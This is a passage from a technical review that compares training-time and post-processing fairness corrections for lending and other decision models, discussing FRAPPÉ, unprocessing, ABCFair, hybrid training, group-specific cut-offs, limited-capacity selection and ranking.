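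They also identify a restricted class, all linear models that may use every input and are trained on squared error, for which correcting the scores afterwards is as good as retraining. The fairness definition here is weaker than equalised odds. It requires only that the score be uncorrelated with group membership after removing what the outcome explains linearly. The best fair model is then a combination of the original score and the group label, which the lender can compute without going back to the inputs.

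### FRAPPÉ: turning a penalty into a correction

Ţifrea and colleagues extend the idea of an exact match to any fairness penalty by making the correction depend on the inputs. Their method, FRAPPÉ, keeps the base model fixed and trains a term to add to its output.

Linear regression shows why this can work. The score is $\theta^\top x$, where $x$ lists an applicant's features and $\theta$ their weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights, which minimise the average squared error $L(\theta)$ over $n$ past cases. Any other model's error on a case is the difference between its score and the base score, plus the base model's error. Squaring and averaging gives

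$$L(\theta)=L(\theta_0)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(\theta^\top x_i-\theta_0^\top x_i\big)^2+\frac2n\sum_i(\theta-\theta_0)^\top x_i\,\big(\theta_0^\top x_i-y_i\big).$$

The last term is zero. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, because otherwise a change in that input's weight would have reduced them further. Adding the fairness penalty to both sides gives

$$L(\theta)+\lambda D(\theta)=L(\theta_0)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(\theta^\top x_i-\theta_0^\top x_i\big)^2+\lambda D(\theta).$$

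The left side is the objective for retraining with a penalty. The right side is the constant $L(\theta_0)$ plus the objective for a correction that stays close to the old scores while reducing disparity. Adding a constant doesn't change which weights minimise an objective, so the same weights minimise both objectives for every $\lambda$ and every penalty $D$, and the two approaches trace the same frontier.

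The running example shows the same split. Of A's 300 applicants at 0.6, 60% repay, so giving them a new score $t$ produces an average squared error of $0.24+(t-0.6)^2$. The first part is there whatever the lender does. The second depends only on the old and new scores, so this part of the correction doesn't need the outcomes at all. (The penalty may still need them, for instance to compare error rates.)

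Ţifrea and colleagues prove the result for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. There the squared distance becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old probability $s$ and the new one $s'$:

$$s\ln\frac{s}{s'}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-s'}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the quantity that FairScoreTransformer minimises.

The proof requires a base model that is already the best of its kind on the data, and an added term that can use the same inputs in the same linear way. The one-input model above violates the first condition, because its errors are still correlated with $X$. Suppose the lender applies the squared-distance version of FRAPPÉ to it anyway, with a linear added term and a penalty strong enough to force equalised odds. The result uses only $X$ and gives scores of 0.692 and 0.308. Its squared error is 0.172, compared with 0.16 for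 the best fair model and 0.25 from correcting the score alone. A cut-off of 0.5 again gives 20% error. Access to the inputs closes most of the gap in squared error here, even though the equivalence fails.

### Does the match hold for neural networks?

No such proof exists for neural networks, so Ţifrea and colleagues ran experiments instead. They made FRAPPÉ versions of four in-processing methods, including MinDiff and exponentiated gradient. Together, the four methods target demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The base model was a neural network with three hidden layers for two of the methods and logistic regression for the other two, and the added term was linear for all four. The original and FRAPPÉ versions had similar frontiers on every dataset they tried, including Adult, COMPAS and two collections of high-school exam results.

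A linear term was therefore enough to correct a much more complex model. In a comparison on Adult and COMPAS, the complex model with a linear correction matched in-processing with an equally complex model and beat in-processing with a linear one. The fairness correction can be simple if the base model supplies the predictive power.

FRAPPÉ was much faster than retraining the whole network. Tracing MinDiff's frontier on Adult required training with eight penalty weights, ten times each. This took 85.4 minutes with retraining and 11.7 minutes with FRAPPÉ, including the time to train its base model. For a method that targets demographic parity, the times were 113.4 and 14.8 minutes.

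FRAPPÉ also works with models that MinDiff can't train directly, such as random forests, which don't learn by gradients. Ţifrea and colleagues compared it on these models with FairProjection, a post-processing method that applies a separate transformation to each group. On four datasets, FRAPPÉ reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates by 32% to 53% more than FairProjection did, while raising prediction error by no more than 2%.

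Correcting the scores had the clearest advantage over retraining when few people had a recorded group. Ţifrea and colleagues trained on all of the Adult training data but kept group labels for only 1% of people, and then for 0.1%, which is fewer than 50 people. At 0.1%, MinDiff did little better, if at all, than a crude baseline that randomly replaces some of the base model's decisions with favourable ones. The network had overfitted the penalty to the few labelled people, so the gap in false positive rates vanished for them but grew on new cases. Stopping the training early limited this but also made the network's predictions less accurate. FRAPPÉ reached similarly small gaps and kept its accuracy, because the base model had already learned to predict from everyone's data and only the small added term depended on the scarce labels. This was tested on only one dataset, but the reason for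 the result isn't specific to Adult.

### FRAPPÉ is not a cut-off in disguise

FRAPPÉ counts as post-processing because it leaves the base model unchanged. But its added term depends on all of an applicant's features, so it can reorder people within a group, which a monotone transformation never does. Suppose homeowners are more common in A, so the term subtracts 0.05 from every homeowner's score. A homeowner in B who started at 0.62 now ranks below a tenant in B who started at 0.60.

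Ţifrea and colleagues found that, in practice, the added term varies among people in the same group. In the Adult data, among people of the same gender, it was strongly correlated with marital status and other features that predict income. In COMPAS, among people of the same race, it was correlated with the number of prior offences. The researchers credit this flexibility for FRAPPÉ's advantage over methods that transform each group's scores separately.

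At decision time, FRAPPÉ needs an applicant's full set of features but not their group, which separate cut-offs require. A bank that receives only a score from a credit agency can use FRAPPÉ only if it has suitable features of its own.

### What makes the two equivalent

Correcting the scores can match retraining in two ways. The first uses only the score and group membership. The score must keep everything in the inputs that the best fair model would use to predict the outcome, the lender must be allowed to use group membership, and the fairness definition must depend only on groups, outcomes and decisions. Calibration within groups is not enough to guarantee equivalence. A nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal result, and a multicalibrated score is enough to match a restricted class of models.

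The second route lets the correction use the inputs. For generalised linear models, the corrected model then exactly matches a penalised model, as long as the base model is fully trained and the added term has the same form. For neural networks, the evidence for a match is experimental.

A lender can check whether the first route is available by testing whether any recorded feature still predicts repayment among past applicants with the same score and group. If none does, retraining has no further information to use. If one does, a retrained model might use it, and the lender can estimate how much accuracy it could gain by training one fair model on all the inputs and comparing it with the corrected scores at the same disparity.

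## Which approach keeps more accuracy in controlled comparisons?

Retraining can beat a corrected score when the score has lost information that a fair rule would need. Many researchers have assumed that this is common with real models, but only experiments can show how often it happens. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) repeats the usual view that in-processing can balance accuracy and fairness better because it optimises them together. Much of the older evidence for this view has the two faults that Cruz and Hardt identified, because it compares methods that left different amounts of disparity and started from different base models.

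The differences between base models can be large. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found in *FFB* that the accuracy reported on the Adult dataset varied by up to 17 percentage points across a handful of earlier papers. They attribute this to inconsistent data preparation and train-test splits.

A recent credit-scoring comparison shows how much the starting point matters. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. It measured disparity as the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's, so 1 means parity.

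| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, uncorrected | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, uncorrected | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing lost 2.7 AUC points compared with the uncorrected neural network but gained 3.1 compared with the logistic regression. Reweighting the training data, a form of pre-processing, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lost 1.1 AUC points. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume, and the figures suggest that a large reduction in disparity is possible with little loss of AUC. But they don't show whether in-processing or post-processing keeps more accuracy, and AUC would be a poor measure for that comparison because separate cut-offs never change it.

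### Unprocessing

To compare methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt recover an unconstrained model from each fair one, a step they call unprocessing. Like post-processing, it chooses separate cut-offs for each group, but only to maximise accuracy. If $\pi_r(f)$ is the model $f$ with the most accurate cut-offs that keep the gap at or below $r$, then unprocessing is $\pi_\infty(f)$, which puts no limit on the gap.

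The penalised model from the running example shows how it works. With a penalty weight just above 3.25 and a shared cut-off of 0.5, that model approved 40% of A and 60% of B and was 64% accurate. A researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Keep the model's scores but drop the shared cut-off.
2. Use held-out data to find the most accurate cut-off for each group. A's cut-off falls, which brings back the applicants who originally scored 0.6, and B's rises, which excludes those who originally scored 0.4. The model now approves 70% of A and 30% of B with 70% accuracy, exactly like the base model.
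3. Post-process this unconstrained version to any gap of interest. At 20 points, the size of the gap that the penalised model left, accuracy is 68%.

The penalised scores could therefore have given four more points of accuracy at the same absolute gap. The penalty had only moved the two groups' scores too far past each other for a single cut-off to work well, without destroying any information.

Unprocessing can't always restore all the lost accuracy. If training made the model give the same score to applicants who previously scored 0.4 and 0.6, no cut-off could separate them again, and the unprocessed model would be only 66% accurate. The shortfall measures how much predictive information the fairness method lost.

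On the largest income dataset in their study, Cruz and Hardt applied unprocessing to models trained with exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, the two strongest in-processing methods they tested. Before unprocessing, these models hardly overlapped with ordinary ones on a chart of accuracy against disparity, but afterwards the two sets formed overlapping clusters. On that dataset, moving cut-offs could undo or reproduce most of what the fairness constraint had done in training.

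### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt then ran the comparison on five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large census survey. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, change of address and employment, using datasets of 0.6 to 2.3 million rows. They measured disparity as the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two of four racial groups.

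The contest had 20 entrants. Four were ordinary learners: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The rest paired a learner with a fairness method:

| Method | Type | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | Pre-processing | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Pre-processing | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | In-processing | 4 |
| Grid search, the simpler version of exponentiated gradient | In-processing | 3 |
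| FairGBM | In-processing | 1 |

They trained each entrant on 60% of the data with 50 randomly chosen settings, producing 1,000 models per task. They unprocessed all 1,000 on another 20% and picked the most accurate, regardless of disparity. They then used the same 20% to compute the best cut-offs for that model at every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. They used the final 20% to compare the resulting frontier with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

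On all five tasks, the single corrected model was at least as accurate as every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The result was the same when the tests included only the two largest racial groups, and again on a survey of medical spending with about 49,000 people. In total, the comparison covered 11 settings and 11,000 models.

The 11 settings were not equally demanding. With two racial groups, the most accurate model on the employment and change-of-address tasks already had a gap below one point, so there was almost nothing to correct. The medical survey was small, and its confidence intervals were wide enough to hide a modest advantage for retraining. The four-group census tasks provide most of the evidence because they had larger gaps to correct. On the income task, for instance, the uncorrected gap was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

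Cruz and Hardt deliberately excluded COMPAS and German credit, two datasets popular in the field. Other researchers had found measurement bias and leaked outcomes in COMPAS. The German credit data has only 1,000 rows, dates from the 1970s and doesn't reliably record applicants' sex.

### Where the best score came from

The most accurate model was based on gradient boosting in all five main tasks. For income and health insurance, it was plain gradient boosting. For commuting time and employment, it was gradient boosting on data treated with the correlation remover, which strips out the linear relationship between the inputs and group membership. For change of address, it was gradient boosting with the grid-search method. In these last three tasks, the winning "post-processed" model was a fairness-aware model that the researchers had first unprocessed and then corrected again.

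This doesn't undermine the finding about the final step. The selection ignored disparity, so a fairness method could be selected only if it produced more accurate scores. The experiment shows that a lender should get the most accurate score it can, even if that score comes from a fairness method rather than an ordinary model, and then set cut-offs.

Cruz and Hardt mention some possible reasons why fairness methods might produce better scores, including that a constraint can help a model cope with mislabelled data. Fairness methods can also use far more computing power. On the income task, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone, and each of its final models combines several classifiers. Chance would also explain much of the pattern. Each task compared six kinds of boosted model, with 50 models of each kind, and only one kind was ordinary. If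 all six were equally accurate after unprocessing, the ordinary kind would come first on about one task in six. It came first on two of the five tasks, so the results are no sign that ordinary training is worse.

The experiments were limited in four ways. All the data were tables, where gradient boosting tends to do very well and probably comes close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt suggest that this is why the known counterexamples never appeared. They tested only one definition of fairness, based on error-rate gaps. The corrected model used race for every decision, which exponentiated gradient and FairGBM don't need to do. They could include only methods with usable public software.

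### Without group membership at decision time

The result changes when group membership is unavailable. Xian and Zhao tested a correction that estimates each person's group from their other features in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. In a yes-or-no problem under demographic parity, it averages the groups' cut-offs, weighted by the person's estimated probability of belonging to each group. If the cut-offs were 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B, an applicant with an estimated 75% chance of belonging to A would face a cut-off of 0.6.

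They compared it with two other post-processing methods and two in-processing methods: a reductions method in the style of exponentiated gradient, and adversarial training. The data included Adult, COMPAS and two versions of census income, one with two income classes and the other with five classes and five racial groups. They also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which of 28 occupations a person had, using 393,423 short biographies, and compared results for men and women.

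In-processing could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not bring the disparity as low as post-processing could, above all in the problems with more than two classes. For a lender that can accept a moderate gap, in-processing may therefore be the better choice under these conditions, and for one that needs a very small gap, it often isn't available at all. (FRAPPÉ, which also works without group membership, matched the in-processing methods it was built from.)

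Xian and Zhao attribute the pattern to optimisation. Their correction uses a linear programme, which software can solve exactly. The reductions method trains and combines many classifiers, and they stopped it at 50 rounds. Adversarial training optimises two conflicting goals at once and is unstable.

The in-processing methods trained on all the data that post-processing had to divide between its base model and its correction. On Adult and COMPAS, in-processed models trained on 70% of the data and post-processed base models on 35%. Some of the accuracy advantage on those datasets may therefore come from the larger training set, which is another case of unequal base models. The difference was smaller on the larger datasets, at 70% against 63% for census income and 70% against 56% for the biographies.

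The other detail is that the reductions method handles only two classes, which puts in-processing at a disadvantage. Adversarial training was therefore the only in-processing method tested on the biographies and the five-class income task. Its poor results there are good evidence about adversarial training but weaker evidence about in-processing in general.

Xian and Zhao also tried recalibrating the base model before correcting it. This often reduced the disparity, raised accuracy or did both, though not consistently across datasets, models and fairness definitions. Recalibration plausibly helps because, without group labels, the correction depends on estimated probabilities of both group membership and the outcome. If the estimates of group membership are wrong, the lender can appear to meet its target without actually meeting it. Xian and Zhao's analysis also shows that a given error in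 those estimates can reduce accuracy more when the permitted gap is smaller.

The base model was generally more accurate when it had access to group membership, and in most cases the correction then reached smaller gaps between groups. This fits Cruz and Hardt's results, where the corrections had the true group label for everyone. Both sets of experiments favour post-processing at low disparity. They differ at higher accuracy, where missing group labels and smaller training sets put post-processing at a disadvantage.

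### Decisions or scores?

The ranking can also reverse when researchers measure a different property of the same models. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and one post-processing method, Cruz and Hardt's separate cut-offs. It recorded the best performance each method achieved within a fixed limit on disparity, to avoid comparing methods at different levels of disparity.

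Their main example predicts who has public health insurance from census data. It limits how far any group's rate of positive predictions may deviate from the overall rate, as a share of that overall rate. For decisions, the accuracy of each method was as follows when the limit applied to several protected characteristics, one at a time:

| Largest permitted deviation | Separate cut-offs | Exponentiated gradient | The other eight methods |
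|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met the limit |
| 30% | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met the limit |
| 50% | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.6–78.9% for seven, none for the eighth |

An uncorrected model was 78.8% accurate. At the loosest limit, the choice of method made little difference, except for exponentiated gradient. At the tighter limits, only separate cut-offs met the target while staying close to the original accuracy.

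To evaluate scores, Defrance and colleagues compared the groups' mean scores and measured performance by AUC. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 81.2%. Penalizing the distance between the model's scores and the nearest fair scores kept AUC at 81.2% at every limit. AUC fell to between 68.0% and 69.6% with separate cut-offs, and to between 65.1% and 71.1% with exponentiated gradient.

Most of that drop occurs because both methods return a yes or a no, and a ranking with only two levels has many ties. In the running example, replacing the scores with the decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.70 before the lender makes any fairness correction. An organisation that needs scores could use quantile matching or FairScoreTransformer, but ABCFair included no post-processing method that corrects scores. Its result is therefore a reason to choose a correction that suits the output,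 but it doesn't justify preferring training-time methods for scores.

Accuracy depends on which outcomes the researchers treat as correct. ABCFair also includes data on 856 school students with two sets of labels, people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results. The models learned from the guesses, which were more biased. More fairness meant less accuracy when the models were tested against other guesses, as usual, but more accuracy when they were tested against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses also did worse than others on the actual results. With so few students this is only suggestive, but it raises a problem for every other comparison here. If past decisions or prejudices have distorted the recorded outcomes, the method that keeps the most accuracy may just be the one that best reproduces the distortion.

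### How much depends on tuning?

An in-processing method has to be tuned, so a weak result may reflect too little tuning. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, all on in-processing methods, using tables, photographs of faces and online comments. On the tables and photographs, accuracy was stable during training, but the disparity measures varied much more. Two people who stop training the same method at different points could therefore report quite different trade-offs. Han and colleagues got better results when they lowered the learning rate in stages and stopped only once it was very small.

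For most methods, a larger penalty weight reliably reduced disparity, but adversarial training produced points scattered across the chart with no clear trade-off. The best overall method penalised the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence between predictions and group membership. It did particularly well on tabular data but less well on images. Few earlier papers had used it as a baseline. A comparison that includes only adversarial training and a simple penalty could therefore underrate in-processing. The study of online comments, which used BERT to turn each comment into a list of numbers, found broadly similar trade-offs between accuracy and disparity. None of these experiments included post-processing.

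Results on some datasets are too noisy to use for ranking methods. Han and colleagues ran an ordinary model ten times with different data splits. In the German credit data, its approval gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. In a large census dataset, its racial gap averaged 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the original disparity varies that much by chance, a method can seem to remove most of it even if it has no effect.

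Given this background, Cruz and Hardt's 50 settings per method seem reasonably generous to the training-time methods. Using the same number of settings also gave those methods more computing time, because exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as the base model across the tasks, while solving for the post-processing cut-offs usually took a few seconds. With equal computing time, post-processing would have had many more base models to choose from.

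But their post-processed frontier benefited from tuning too, since it started from the best of 1,000 models. A lender with a single, untuned model shouldn't expect its corrected version to beat every carefully tuned rival. The blanks in the ABCFair table mean only that none of the penalty strengths Defrance and colleagues tried met the limit, and they acknowledge that filling the table would take many more.

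More tuning doesn't always make in-processing perform as well as post-processing. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that post-processing had the better trade-offs on synthetic records generated with formal privacy protection, and that tuning didn't change this overall conclusion.

### Shaping scores in training, then setting cut-offs

*FedFACT* (2025), a method for organisations that train a model jointly without pooling their data, treats the two approaches as complementary because training can change what the model learns and post-processing can adjust its outputs with little computation.

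Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) designed a hybrid for this purpose in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains a model so that it will lose less accuracy when a lender later moves the cut-offs. It rests on a simple decomposition. Suppose the lender starts with no approval gap and then allows a gap of $\delta$. If $s$ is an applicant's true probability of repaying, given the features the model has learned, then

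$$\text{accuracy}(\delta)=\text{accuracy}(0)+E\big[\,|2s-1|\cdot \mathbf 1\{s \text{ lies between the group's cut-offs for gaps } 0 \text{ and } \delta\}\,\big].$$

The second term is the accuracy that the lender regains by accepting some disparity. In the continuous version of the running example, allowing a 20-point gap instead of none lowers A's cut-off from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises B's from 0.3 to 0.4. This reverses 100 decisions in each group, and each reversal regains an average of 0.3 correct decisions, for a total of three points of accuracy. The same small relaxation would regain more if more of the applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 in A were close to 0.7, and more of those between 0.3 and 0.5 in B were close to 0.3.

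During training, GFB therefore penalises scores between the accuracy-maximising cut-off and the zero-gap cut-off, in proportion to their distance from the latter. A prediction loss counteracts this penalty, which doesn't protect accuracy at a zero gap by itself. An inner training step fits the best predictor to the current features, and an outer step adjusts the features. Afterwards the lender sets cut-offs in the ordinary way and can change the permitted gap without retraining.

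Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with FairBayes, which applies the cut-offs of Zeng and colleagues to an ordinary network, and with EPO and FairBiNN, which retrain a network for each trade-off. They used two face-photograph datasets, CelebA and UTKFace, along with Adult and COMPAS. They summarised each method's frontier in a single number, the area of the accuracy–disparity chart that its results improve on, with a larger area being better.

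| Dataset | FairBayes (cut-offs only) | EPO (retraining) | FairBiNN (retraining) | GFB (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.816 |

Cut-offs alone did better than both retraining methods only on Adult. They came last of the four methods on COMPAS, but that result is weak because the standard deviations over five runs were as high as 0.084. The clearest evidence for training-time methods comes from UTKFace, where FairBiNN led cut-offs alone by 0.068, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Post-processing also has the least theoretical support on images, because a network's scores for photographs may be further from the true probabilities than boosted trees' scores for census records.

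The methods rank differently on a second measure, which is also an area but reflects how bad a method's worst results are, so smaller is better. On UTKFace it was 0.156 for cut-offs alone, 0.258 for FairBiNN and 0.444 for EPO, and cut-offs alone also beat both retraining methods on the other three datasets. Retraining produced some excellent models and some poor ones. An organisation would have more reason to care about the worst results if it could train only a few models, rather than training many and keeping the best.

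GFB beat cut-offs alone on both measures on all four datasets, although on Adult the difference was well within the variation between runs. If an ordinary network already gave the true probabilities, no hybrid could do better than cut-offs on its scores, at least for demographic parity with known groups. The gains on the face photographs therefore suggest that the ordinary networks did not give the true probabilities and that the extra training partly corrected this. So far, Sakata and Fukuchi have tested GFB only for demographic parity between two groups and have not extended it to equalised odds.

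## Where does each approach break down in practice?

The best comparisons so far used large datasets and fitted the cut-offs on a separate sample. They set no limit on how many people a model could approve, and they assumed the recorded outcomes were correct. In practice, organisations often can't meet all of these conditions.

### Small groups and reused data

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a common tool from the Fairlearn software package that sets a separate cut-off for each group. The eight evaluations covered reoffending, income, consumer loans, agricultural loans, medical care, school results and bar exams, with the bar-exam data used twice. Narla trained two or three kinds of model in each evaluation, 21 combinations in all, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions.

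| Gap before the correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The tool worked best on the bar-exam data, where it cut one model's gap from 32.9 points to 1.1. Counting only one version of that dataset lowers the success rate for large gaps to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on the version.

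Four of the five failures with large gaps came from COMPAS and census income data, where tiny groups determined the result. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one has a rate of either 0% or 100%, and one changed decision in a group of seven moves its rate by 14 points. The two COMPAS models that got worse both ended with a gap of 71.4 points, or five-sevenths, so the decisions about those seven people probably determined it. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap narrowed for all six models on the two datasets. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap fell from 38.5 points to 18.7, whereas with every group included it had risen from 54.5 to 71.4.

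A minimum group size of 30 is still low. If the true rate is 50%, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 19 percentage points in a group of seven, 9 in a group of 30 and less than 2 in a group of 1,000.

The fifth failure was a random forest predicting school results, whose gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3 because Narla had fitted the cut-offs on the same records that trained the model, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. A random forest can almost memorise its training records. This one classified all of them correctly, so its scores for those pupils were a poor guide to how new pupils' scores would fall around a cut-off. When Narla fitted the cut-offs on a held-out quarter of the training data instead, the gap fell to 0.7 points. The same change fixed the random forest on the medical data, where the gap had risen from 8.9 points to 25.3 and now fell from 8.6 to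 3.7. The other two kinds of model memorise less, and held-out data gave them smaller improvements than reused data had, perhaps because it left fewer records for training.

Each of the five failures therefore disappears under one of the two checks. But Narla reports each check for only two datasets, so it isn't clear how all 21 combinations would perform with both adequate groups and held-out data. Training-time penalties have a similar weakness, since MinDiff overfitted when fewer than 50 people had group labels.

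Narla also found that identical runs gave different results. ThresholdOptimizer decides some cases at random, and fixing the base model's random seed doesn't fix the seed for those decisions. An organisation that overlooked this could give the same applicant different answers on different days.

### When the correction also changes the objective

Cut-offs widened 3 of 4 gaps in models that were already nearly fair, but the evidence of harm is weaker than that count makes it seem. One of the three gaps grew by only 0.1 points. The other two came from the agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business rather than types of people. The larger of these two increases was from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

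The consumer loans, from the lending platform Lending Club, suggest a reason for those increases. The models predicted default, and Narla compared the results across four income bands. Before the correction, gradient boosting flagged borrowers in the lowest band 2.8 times as often as those in the highest, although they defaulted only 1.44 times as often. The correction reduced the ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from less than 4% overall to about 40% in every band. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of those flagged would have repaid.

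This happened because the correction also changed what the cut-offs were meant to achieve. The original models used a cut-off of 0.5, which maximises accuracy. Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaulters flagged and the share of repayers not flagged. Let $\pi$ be the share of borrowers who default. Flagging someone with default probability $q$ raises the first share in proportion to $q/\pi$ and lowers the second in proportion to $(1-q)/(1-\pi)$. Without any fairness constraint, flagging therefore pays when

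$$\frac{q}{\pi}>\frac{1-q}{1-\pi},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\pi.$$

For Lending Club, the best cut-off drops from 0.5 to about 0.2 even before any fairness constraint is applied. For the agricultural loans, which have a default rate of 5%, it drops to about 0.05. Gradient boosting flagged about 2% of those businesses before the correction and between 16% and 19% of each type after it. The groups' rates couldn't be far apart when the model flagged so few businesses, so the wider gap after the correction may come from flagging more of them rather than from the fairness constraint.

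The same change of objective distorts the measured loss of accuracy. On one version of the bar-exam data, the correction lowered accuracy by 15.9 points for gradient boosting and 14.8 for logistic regression. Some of that loss comes from equalising rates and some from optimising for balanced accuracy. Separating the two would require an uncorrected model with cut-offs chosen for balanced accuracy, which Narla did not run. An organisation that wants to measure the accuracy lost to fairness should keep the objective the same before and after the correction.

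### Limited places

Many organisations have money or staff for only a fixed number of people, usually called $k$, so they select the $k$ people with the highest scores instead of approving everyone above a cut-off. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) studied four such cases in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*. Three came from their earlier work with public agencies, and they added the fourth because its data are public.

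| Problem | Places | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 | Race |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | Median income |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Age relative to school year |
| Help for classroom projects that may miss their funding target | 1,000 | Poverty level |

Lamba and colleagues measured disparity as the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, since the main harm in the programmes they studied is missing someone who needs help. The uncorrected models had disparities of 30% to 100%. They then tried a training constraint that required almost equal rates of missed cases. It reduced the disparity slightly in three problems and made it considerably worse in El Salvador.

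The constraint applied to decisions at the model's default cut-off, but the programmes would use a different one. In the running example, suppose the lender trains a model to approve exactly half of each group at a cut-off of 0.5, and training changes only the scores of applicants near that cut-off. If the lender can then make only 500 loans, it picks the 500 applicants with the highest scores, who are the ones who started at 0.8. Of these, 400 are in A and 100 in B, so the approval rates are 40% and 10%, the same as without the constraint.

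A lender can set separate cut-offs for each group to match the actual number of places. Going further down a group's list raises its true positive rate, so for a given total, only one split between the groups equalises the rates, apart from ties. With 500 loans, the lender would make about 282 in A and 218 in B, giving both groups a true positive rate of 37.6%, but the share of loans repaid would fall from 80% to 75.3%. With only 200 loans, a split of 120 and 80 equalises the rates without lowering the share repaid, because everyone selected still has a score of 0.8.

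The four real problems were more like the second case. Group-specific cut-offs removed the disparity entirely in most of them, with negligible loss of accuracy. Lamba and colleagues suggest that this is because places were scarce, so there were many ways to choose $k$ people at equally high risk. They also tested the method as an agency would use it, working out how many people to select from each group in one period and then applying those numbers to a later one. Fixing numbers rather than cut-offs kept the programme within its capacity when scores drifted.

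Choosing the fairest of the models already trained could remove the disparity in the crowdfunding problem, but only by losing nearly half of the model's precision, the share of selected projects that actually needed help. In the housing problem, it didn't reduce the disparity at all.

These results count against one training method used outside the conditions it was designed for. Lamba and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think a training constraint for the top $k$ should be possible. It would be hard to build because a small change in the model's parameters can change who is in the top $k$, which makes the loss jump.

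### Rankings and matching

In a ranking, the order matters as well as who is included. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that training a model to produce fair scores and then sorting by them can't reach every achievable trade-off between usefulness and fairness. This is because each score describes one person, while the fairness of a list depends on everyone in it.

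A fixed score based on qualifications and group can fail to produce the fairest ranking, even with only three equally qualified job applicants. Suppose an employer gives the first applicant 1 unit of attention, the second 0.5 and the third 0.39. If one applicant is from group A and two are from group B, the gap between the groups' average attention is 0.56 with A's applicant first, 0.36 with that applicant last and 0.19 with that applicant in the middle. If two are from A and one is from B, the gap is smallest with B's applicant in the middle. A fixed score can't put the single applicant in the middle in either case, because it always puts all of one group ahead of the other. The employer gains nothing from the less fair order, since the applicants are equally qualified.

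Singh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness to the scores doesn't always solve this. Their alternative is a post-processing method that builds the list from the top. At each position, it tries the best remaining person from each group and keeps the four most promising partial lists. On synthetic data with known qualifications, this method came close to the best possible trade-offs and clearly beat trained scores. On COMPAS, it did better than trained scores when fairness had a high weight, and about as well or slightly better otherwise. The COMPAS comparison is harder to interpret because the post-processing used predictions from gradient boosting, while the trained scores came from a linear model.

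Post-processing is also difficult when applicants compete for different places, because a small change to one applicant's score can change other applicants' outcomes. School systems and medical residency programmes often use deferred acceptance, in which each place provisionally holds its best applicant and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Suppose three applicants score 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, and all rank the places in the same order. Raising the third score by 0.03 gives that applicant the best place and moves each of the other two down to their next choice.

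In *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, Singh and Prasad (2026) study a correction for two-sided matching systems. It removes from a trained model's internal description of each applicant the direction that separates the groups, then reruns the matching. They can guarantee a limit on the loss in match quality only if everyone on each side agrees on how to rank the other. They therefore propose a screen that approves the edit, rejects it or declares the market out of scope. The screen gave the intended verdict for all 30 synthetic markets tested, but with so few markets, the true rate of wrongful approvals could be as high as 16%.

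None of the three more realistic markets met the conditions for the full guarantee. They met a looser version of those conditions in 90% to 100% of trials with a simple matrix factorisation model, but never with either of two kinds of neural network. The base model therefore determined whether the correction was safe to use, even though post-processing is usually model-agnostic.

### Synthetic training data

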